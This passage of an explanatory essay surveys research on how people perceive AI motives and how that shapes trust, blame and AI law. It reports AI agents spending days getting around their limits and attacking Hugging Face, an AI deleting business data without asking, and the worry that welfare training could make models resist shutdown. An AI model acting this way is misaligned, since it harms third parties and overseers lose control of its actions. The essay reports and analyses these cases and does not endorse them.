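The blanket ban on "want" is harder to defend, for the reasons raised in the dispute over Patel's essay. A reader who learns only that AI doesn't want anything may not expect it to work around an obstacle. Navaroli herself likens OpenAI's agents to a young relative who got onto a hotel's wi-fi after noticing how the passwords worked and because of "a ton of motivation". Her comparison makes the agents seem unthreatening, but it still attributes a motive to them.

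Some critics, including Ball in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, blame the AI industry for imposing the story that AI could destroy humanity. Companies may well benefit when people think their products are powerful enough to be dangerous. But Čapek's play about robots that wipe out humanity appeared about a century before companies began selling chatbots, so the industry could have spread the story without starting it.

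### Reason without feeling

Many people also expect AI to be coldly rational, and psychologists have measured this expectation more directly. In *Lay belief about AI and its decision-making* (2026), researchers asked 100 people to complete the sentence "I think that a typical person will make decisions largely based on ____" by choosing a number from 1 (feeling) to 9 (reason). Half of them saw "AI" in place of "person". The average was 8.35 for AI, close to the maximum for reason, and 4.33 for a person.

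On a scale like this, people can rate reason higher only by rating feeling lower, although a decision can involve plenty of both. In a second study, 101 people therefore rated the two separately for a person and for an AI. The rating for reason minus the rating for feeling averaged 5.78 for AI, so people thought it relied far more on reason than on feeling. The average for a person was −1.68, slightly in favour of feeling.

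The researchers then tested whether this belief affects behaviour. They told 630 people that another player, either a human or a recently developed AI, would split a dollar with them. Everyone received an offer of 10 cents. They could accept it, or reject it and leave both players with nothing.

| Who seemed to make the offer | Accepted 10 cents |
|---|---|
| An AI | 49.2% |
| A human | 37.5% |

Accepting a stingy offer is the better choice for anybody who cares only about money. The researchers think people became more calculating because they saw their opponent as calculating, and people's ratings of the other player were consistent with this. But they gave these ratings after deciding, so some may have adjusted their view of the opponent to fit their choice. People also often reject stingy offers to punish a selfish partner. An offer from a machine may be less insulting, and give them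 less reason to punish, if they think the machine had no ill will. About half still rejected the AI's offer, perhaps because they disliked the unequal split whoever had proposed it.

The view of AI as purely rational also weakened during the game. The gap between reason and feeling was 1.27 points for the AI, compared with 5.78 in the earlier study. The two studies worded the question differently, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but people may hold a firmer view of "a typical AI" than of a particular one that has just offered them 10 cents.

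*Lay belief about AI and its decision-making* suggests, but didn't test, that fiction also contributed to this picture, since many fictional robots lack emotions or struggle to understand new ones. People have other reasons for the belief, because computers do arithmetic perfectly and don't get tired or lose their temper. The ratings also agree with the surveys of mind perception, in which people attributed to machines some capacity to act and almost none to feel.

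People can find coldness in an AI attractive. Earlier research cited in the paper found that people expect AI to do well at objective tasks but are sceptical of its recommendations about pleasures. The paper also cites a 2021 survey in which a majority of Europeans supported replacing members of national parliaments with algorithms. These respondents may have had in mind something like Weber's impersonal official, or they may have disliked their politicians. In either case, ratings of reason and feeling don't show how much weight people expect an algorithm to give to their welfare.

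### Whether a cleverer machine would be kinder

*Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (Myers and Everett, 2026) reports nine studies with nearly 4,000 people in Britain. Participants who learned that an AI was more intelligent repeatedly expected it to be more moral as well. This suggests that they don't think of AI as just a calculator, since they would have no reason to expect a better calculator to be kinder.

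In one study, 695 people read about either a man called Tom or an AI called OmegaAI. Some read that experts had found its or his intelligence to be extremely high, some that they had found it to be very low, and others read about high or low morality instead. The description of high intelligence didn't mention kindness or honesty, yet people rated the intelligent man and AI as more moral than the unintelligent ones.

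This might mean only that a clever machine would know more about morality. To predict human behaviour well, it would have to know that people object to theft, even if it had no objection itself. Myers and Everett therefore separated moral competence from moral motivation. Competence covers understanding moral norms, predicting whether an action will turn out well or badly, and explaining why it was right or wrong. Motivation covers wanting to avoid harm and help others, and caring about fairness. They also told participants to understand intelligence only as the ability to achieve "whatever goal" the agent was working towards, which is very close to Bostrom's definition.

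In this version, 362 people rated Tom or OmegaAI on scales from 1 to 7. They then read that a breakthrough had raised his or its intelligence from very low to superhuman, and gave new ratings. The estimates from Myers and Everett's statistical model imply these changes.

| Rating | Change for Tom | Change for OmegaAI |
|---|---|---|
| Moral competence | +2.4 | +2.5 |
| Moral motivation | +0.8 | +1.8 |
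| Trustworthiness | +0.2 | +2.0 |
| Danger | +0.5 | −0.4 |

The rise in moral competence is reasonable, but the rise in moral motivation is much harder to justify, because the participants had learned only that OmegaAI was better at reaching its goals. A more intelligent land optimiser would be better at dividing land, but w would stay the same. People also drew this conclusion more strongly about the AI than about the man, although a clever person has more obvious reasons to behave well, such as needing other people's cooperation. Myers and Everett suggest that people see morality as intuitive in humans, but as something a machine would have to work out.

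Some of the increase may arise because the story starts with a machine of very low intelligence. Such a machine can hardly be motivated to help anyone, so almost any improvement would raise its score. This can't be the whole explanation, because the same pattern appeared when separate groups read about agents of high and low intelligence. The participants were also judging an imaginary system from a few sentences, and all lived in Britain.

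Myers and Everett cite evidence that today's more capable AI systems tend to agree more closely with human moral judgements, which could seem to support people who expect a smarter AI to have better motives. They attribute this agreement to the effort developers put into safety training, not to intelligence itself. If a company cut back on that training, or released a capable model without it, anyone who judged the model's motives by its intelligence would get no warning.

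Ratings of danger were less consistent. They fell slightly for the AI in the table, though the evidence for this is weak, and didn't change when separate groups rated more and less intelligent agents. In the last study, 365 people said directly how they expected a leap in intelligence to change Tom or OmegaAI. They expected both agents to become more trustworthy but also more dangerous. These expectations are compatible because a more capable agent can do more damage if something goes wrong, even if it means well. People who expected a larger rise in moral motivation tended to expect less danger, whereas expecting a larger rise in moral competence made no clear difference.

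### What a worried answer means

Polls that find widespread worry about AI don't show how many people expect it to be malicious. In June 2025 the Pew Research Center asked 5,023 American adults how "the increased use of artificial intelligence in daily life" made them feel. Half were more concerned than excited, and 10% were more excited than concerned. The concerned respondents could have been thinking of lost jobs, faked videos or children who no longer do their own homework, none of which requires AI to have aims of its own.

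People's concern that AI will cause human extinction doesn't show what motives they expect it to have. In April 2023 the polling company YouGov asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. Respondents could have given the same answer whether they feared a hostile AI like the one in *The Terminator*, an indifferent one like those Bostrom describes, or a terrorist using AI to design a virus, in which case only the human would be malicious.

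Loss of control is just as ambiguous, because people can lose control of a lorry on an icy hill as well as a machine that wants power. Asking whether AI might develop "its own goals" is closer to asking about motives, but those goals could be anything from revenge to counting grains of sand, and only some of them involve wishing anybody harm.

A pollster could separate these beliefs by describing a future AI that has killed a large number of people and asking for the most likely reason. The options might be that it wanted to hurt them, that it wanted something else and didn't care what happened to them, that it misunderstood its instructions, or that somebody ordered it to. Only the first option describes malice. Myers and Everett suspect that people find it less natural to imagine a cruel machine than a cruel person. If they are right, fewer people should choose the first option for the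 AI than for a human who had done the same thing.

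## How perceived motives affect trust, blame and regulation

Critics of describing AI in human terms worry that a person who thinks a chatbot means well may take its advice too readily, and that a person who thinks a machine chose to do harm may blame the machine instead of the company that built it. Experiments only partly support these worries. Trust depends more on how intelligent an AI seems than on how human it seems, and people who blame an AI don't always blame its maker less.

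### Seeming clever and seeming to feel

In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) tested whether people who see more of a mind in ChatGPT are more willing to take its advice. They asked 410 American adults questions such as whether Colombia or Germany has more people, showed them an answer supposedly from ChatGPT, and let them change their own. The answers actually came from earlier participants. When the advice contradicted their first choice, people switched 58% of the time.

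The participants also rated ChatGPT from 1 to 100 on ten capacities related to intelligence, such as reasoning and memory, and ten related to experience, such as happiness and fear. The averages were 59 for intelligence and 12 for experience. People who gave higher ratings for intelligence took more of the advice, while those who gave higher ratings for experience took slightly less. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that people may expect an adviser with emotions to be biased or unpredictable on factual questions.

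People who thought ChatGPT more conscious said they trusted it more in general (a correlation of 0.25), but they were no more likely to follow its advice (−0.10), so a survey that asked only about trust would have been misleading.

These are correlations, so people who already relied on ChatGPT may have rated it as more intelligent for that reason. Feelings were also of little use in this task, whereas someone asking for advice about a divorce might prefer an adviser that seemed to have feelings. Perceived intelligence was not a good reason to switch answers in this case, because the advice was right about 62% of the time, no better than the participants managed alone. People who happened to receive more accurate advice did not follow it more often.

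Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, divided trust into belief in a system's ability, integrity and benevolence. They showed 270 American Reddit users an assistant built into an online platform. Users who thought it more intelligent rated it higher on all three. After the researchers controlled for perceived intelligence, seeing the assistant as human-like was reliably associated only with benevolence, the belief that it meant well. Benevolence is the part of trust most relevant to whether a system is indifferent to people. A human-like manner is poor evidence of benevolence, because a company can add it without changing how much weight the system gives to anyone's welfare.

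Describing a product in human terms seems to have little effect on trust. In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) had 954 people choose between pairs of invented products, such as two legal advice systems or two drones, where one was described in human terms and the other was not. People chose the product described in human terms 51% of the time, both when choosing which they would trust and when judging which would work better for its users. Human terms gave a small advantage to personal assistants and recommendation systems, but in the first of the two studies they made people less likely to choose a drone. Participants' comments suggest that they were thinking more about what could go wrong than about the wording. For example, one said they would rather trust AI to transport goods than people.

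### Telling people what a chatbot wants

*Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness* (Pataranutaporn, Liu, Finn and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 310 people talked to a mental health chatbot for about half an hour. Unlike participants in the experiments above, they were told beforehand about the AI's motives. Some read that it cared about their well-being, some that it had no motives, and some that it would try to deceive them. Half of each group used a chatbot based on GPT-3, an early large language model, and half used a version of ELIZA.

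MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?* reports that 88% of people who read that the chatbot was caring believed it, as did 79% of those who read that it had no motives. Only 44% of those who read that it was manipulative believed it. People who expected a caring chatbot rated its advice more highly, although everyone using the same program got the same chatbot. They also wrote to it more warmly, and its replies became warmer in response. Those who expected manipulation wrote more coldly and got colder replies.

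A user can therefore mistake the effect of their own tone for evidence of the chatbot's motives. The effects were stronger with GPT-3 than with ELIZA, probably because GPT-3 could adapt more to what people wrote, and current models adapt far better than either. The figure for the warning may be low partly because people doubted that university researchers would give them a malicious therapist. But it still suggests that a company can persuade people that a chatbot cares more easily than a critic can persuade them to be wary of it.

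### Judging people by intentions and machines by results

Motives matter in a different way once something has gone wrong. Hidalgo and colleagues (2021), in *How Humans Judge Machines*, gave Americans matching scenarios in which either a person or a machine performed the same action. Across dozens of experiments, people judged machines mainly by how much harm they did. Their judgements of humans depended on harm and intention together. Scientific American's *Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines* explains that the two are multiplied in the statistical model for humans. A simplified version is

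judgement of a person = harm × intention

judgement of a machine = harm × a constant

Suppose that a person's blame score is the harm done multiplied by their apparent intention, from 0 to 1, and that a machine's is the harm multiplied by a constant 0.4. For an accident that does 8 units of harm, a person with an intention of 0.1 scores 0.8 and a machine scores 3.2. If the same harm looks deliberate, with an intention of 0.9, the person's score rises to 7.2 while the machine's stays at 3.2. These invented numbers illustrate why people forgive a human more readily than a machine for an accident.

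On this account, showing that a machine had no ill will should do little to excuse it. But intentions may still affect how people judge machines in some cases. Hidalgo and colleagues compared machines with people, whereas other researchers have compared an ordinary machine with one that seems to have a mind.

### Who gets the blame when the AI gets some

In *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, Joo (2024) gave some participants human details about an AI that had done something wrong. In one experiment, an AI that prioritized high-status people for COVID-19 vaccines was described as Tay, a tall 30-year-old who had a dog and liked *Star Wars*. Participants rated how much each party was at fault. In another, an AI that showed violent videos to a small child was described as Tony, who played the guitar and could make intentional decisions. Participants divided 100% of the responsibility among the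 parties.

| Party | Separate ratings from 1 to 7: plain AI | Separate ratings: human details | Shares of 100%: plain AI | Shares of 100%: human details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.36 | 3.03 | 5.8% | 10.2% |
| Programmer | 5.78 | 6.13 | 22.5% | 25.4% |
| Company | 5.63 | 6.04 | 29.5% | 23.2% |
| Government | 5.02 | 5.23 | 11.2% | 11.1% |
| AI management team | Not included | Not included | 31.0% | 30.1% |

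The human details increased blame for the AI in both experiments. The company's share fell only when participants had to divide a fixed amount of blame, so blaming one party more meant blaming another less. When they could blame each party as much as they liked, the company's rating rose slightly, but the rise could have been due to chance. The fall in the company's share only just passed a lenient statistical test, with 101 participants. The company still got more than twice as much blame as the guitar-playing AI.

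*Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) gives another reason to think that people can blame an AI without blaming its developers less. People who stressed the machine's part in a decision blamed its developers more, while those who rejected the idea of blaming machines tended to blame developers less.

Some experiments leave out the developer. In a scenario from *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), a user asked an AI to make money and it hacked into bank accounts. The 50 participants gave the AI an average blame rating of 78 and the user 45. The user's lower rating is reasonable, since the user asked for nothing illegal. These ratings can't show that people excuse the developer, because the scenario involved only the user and the AI.

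American juries often divide fault into percentages, so dividing a fixed total of blame happens outside questionnaires too. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) had 199 Americans act as jurors in cases where AI had caused harm by accident. About 36% gave the AI some of the fault in at least one case. The researchers then told them that an AI is not a legal person and can't bear fault, and asked them to divide the blame again. Three jurors who had first assigned the same shares in a case about a leaked manuscript changed them in different ways.

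| Juror | Victim | Company providing the AI | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| One juror afterwards | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Another juror afterwards | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| The last juror afterwards | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

One juror gave the AI's whole share of the blame to the company. Another increased every remaining share in proportion. The last more than doubled the victim's share and reduced the company's. In 73% of the verdicts that had blamed the AI, the victim's or the user's share became noticeably larger than before. Excluding increases that only kept the shares in proportion lowers the figure to 27%.

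These changes can cost victims money. If damages are $100,000 and the court deducts the victim's share of fault, raising that share from 10% to 25% reduces the payment from $90,000 to $75,000. Under a stricter rule called contributory negligence, a victim with any fault receives nothing.

Seeing a mind in AI explains little of this. The jurors' ratings of how far everyday AI systems can plan or feel correlated only weakly with the fault they gave the AI (0.12 and 0.11), and the true correlations could be zero. Their comments suggest that they were thinking more about who had done what. In a case about lost business files, one juror gave the AI 65% of the fault "because it deleted important business data without checking with anyone first", and gave the company no separate blame because it had not been directly involved. Critics fear that companies will use this excuse. Another juror gave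 the AI 35% but pointed out that it could delete files only if the company's settings let it.

### The suit against OpenAI

Navaroli and other critics argue that talk of AI motives lets companies avoid responsibility. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested a similar claim in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* by having Americans read seven or eight pages about language models or recommendation systems. One version used human-like wording, describing how models "think and make the decisions they do", for example, while the other referred to the mechanisms behind them. Before and after reading, participants ranked the user, the developer and the AI by their responsibility for various harms. The human-like wording did not substantially change the rankings.

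On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, alleging that it was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. Commentators had by then been arguing for months about what the agents wanted, but the state still blamed the developer.

The suit is only modest evidence against the critics. California could not have sued the agents themselves, and a lawsuit shows what the state alleges, not what a court will decide or what the public thinks. But the state's argument about foreseeability suggests that an agent's motive can count against the company. If a dog's owner knows that it chases cyclists, saying that the dog wanted to chase one is no defence. Similarly, a company that knows its agents will go to great lengths to pass a test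 has more reason to keep them away from other people's computers.

The law already holds employers responsible for employees, who undoubtedly have motives. Nguyen and colleagues describe a Pennsylvania case in which a jury found an employee 19% at fault and the employer 45%. The court added the two shares, and the 64% total was enough to make the employer liable for all of the victim's damages. If the law treated an AI like an employee, the AI's share of the fault would likewise pass to the company, however independent the AI seemed.

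Attributing a motive to an AI would help a company more if the account presented the attack as a spontaneous choice that nobody could have expected. Whether the account excuses anyone therefore depends on whether it includes how the motive arose and who could have known about it.

### Rules for human-like services

Legislators can assign responsibility without deciding what an AI wants. In discrimination cases involving automated decisions, a 2026 Colorado law divides fault between developers and deployers according to how much each contributed. The European Union will apply strict liability to AI products released on or after 9 December 2026, so an injured person will not have to prove that the maker was careless.

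China has gone further by regulating AI services that interact like humans. The rules took effect on 15 July 2026. Eight days later, Lim (2026) argued in *The dangerous illusion that AI understands, thinks and cares* that such systems deceive people and put vulnerable users' lives at risk. A draft of the rules, which the Cyberspace Administration of China published in December 2025, covered services that imitate a human personality and form an emotional connection with users. It would have required providers to make clear that the user was talking to an AI, suggest a break after two hours of continuous use, and have a person take over the conversation if the user spoke of suicide. The regulator could have changed these terms before the rules took effect.

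These measures address the chatbot's effect on the user, so they would be just as useful if the chatbot did care, since a devoted friend can also keep somebody talking for too long. But they would have done nothing about the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because those agents weren't acting as companions.

It is unclear whether people's views of AI minds affect which laws they support. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 2,702 people read about an AI that was autonomous, sentient (able to feel), both or neither. Sentience did more to increase people's moral concern for AI, and autonomy did more to make AI seem threatening. But describing an AI as autonomous had no effect on the policies people preferred, and describing it as sentient had inconsistent effects.

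### The dispute over protecting models

On 8 October 2026, Anthropic announced a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models. The ban took effect on 12 November. *Can AI 'feel' pain? Anthropic bans 'cruel' behaviour towards its models*, in the Business Standard, reports that it applies only in extreme cases. Users may still lose their temper, write dark fiction or do research. Anthropic does not claim that its models suffer, and has said it is highly uncertain whether they have moral status, meaning that their interests matter for their own sake.

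Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, argues that AIs are not conscious and do not suffer. He later called protecting their welfare "very dangerous", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings, but Microsoft's AI chief thinks that's a dangerous mistake* (December 2026). He thinks models will be very hard to control if they learn in training that their welfare matters.

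Anthropic's position depends on the possibility that a model can suffer. Even if the chance is small, a ban that barely affects ordinary users may be worthwhile. Suleyman's warning about control would apply even to a model that felt nothing. Such a model could still learn a preference about how people treat it, and would then have a reason to resist anything that conflicted with that preference, including shutdown. The soft robots that Man and Damasio proposed raise the same problem.

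Suleyman's warning about control could therefore be right even if he is wrong about consciousness. But it applies more directly to what developers teach a model than to what they forbid its users to do. A company could stop people from tormenting a chatbot without training the chatbot to value its own welfare, though the ban might still influence future models, which may learn about it from their training text. The most direct test of his claim would be to compare how readily otherwise similar models accept shutdown with and without training to value their own welfare, but nobody has published such an experiment.

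### What labels, wording and design can change

Researchers have studied mistaken ideas about AI more than they have tested ways to correct them. In *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives on Anthropomorphising*, Ferrario, Vinay and colleagues (2026) reviewed 22 studies on chatbots and found little experimental work that could guide designers or regulators.

Labeling a chatbot as an AI corrects the mistaken belief that it is a person. It is unlikely to correct the errors in these experiments, since everyone who took ChatGPT's supposed advice already knew that ChatGPT was an AI. A statement about motives might do more, since most people who read that the mental health chatbot had no motives believed it. But a label saying that an AI has no motives would be misleading on an agent that persistently works around obstacles. Participants' doubts that the chatbot was manipulative also suggest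 that warnings of bad motives may persuade fewer people than reassurance does.

Changing the wording used to describe AI has had little immediate effect on how people see it. Stone (2025), in *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models*, found that 529 people attributed the same mental capacities to language models whether a news story described them in human or computational terms. This agrees with the results of Hou and colleagues and Inie and colleagues. Repeated exposure over years could still have an effect that a single session doesn't. The companion video that Chen and colleagues tested did change people's views, but it included claims about friendship and care, not just different wording.

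A text's claims seem to matter more than whether it uses human terms. Hou and colleagues gave another 97 people articles about severe dangers from AI. These readers came to think AI was worse for society and became less confident that testing could make it safe. For a reporter, saying who gave the system its task is probably more important than replacing "the AI decided" with "the system produced".

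Changing the product itself may work better. Colombatto and colleagues cite driving experiments in which people trusted an automated car more when it had a name, a gender and a voice, though none of these affected how it drove. Ferrario and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis by Klein, which combined many experiments on text chatbots and found that human-like cues slightly increased people's social responses, including trust. Removing the cues might reduce misplaced trust a little, but companies have a reason to leave them in, since they can keep customers coming back.

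### Treating an agent as a tool

A campaign to make AI seem less human could also lead people to make the mechanomorphic mistake that Shevlin warned about, which is to expect an agent to be as passive as a hammer. Researchers have measured this mistake much less than the opposite one of seeing AI as too human. The evidence that it leaves people unprepared comes mainly from incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face, where it is hard to separate the effect of a wrong idea about AI from that of ordinary carelessness.

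Freire and colleagues suggest calling such systems "agentic tools". An agentic tool can pursue a goal and act with some independence, but people set its objectives and limits and remain responsible for it. The term is useful because it alerts people to independent action without implying that the system has feelings or deserves blame. But it could mislead people into thinking that an agent always keeps to the limits they set. OpenAI's agents had clear limits and spent days getting around them.

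Someone who expects this can take precautions without deciding whether an agent wants anything. In the case of the lost business files, the company could have required the AI to ask before deleting anything and kept a backup that the AI couldn't reach. A hammer needs neither precaution, but a new employee with access to the same files would normally work under both, and nobody would see them as an accusation of malice.
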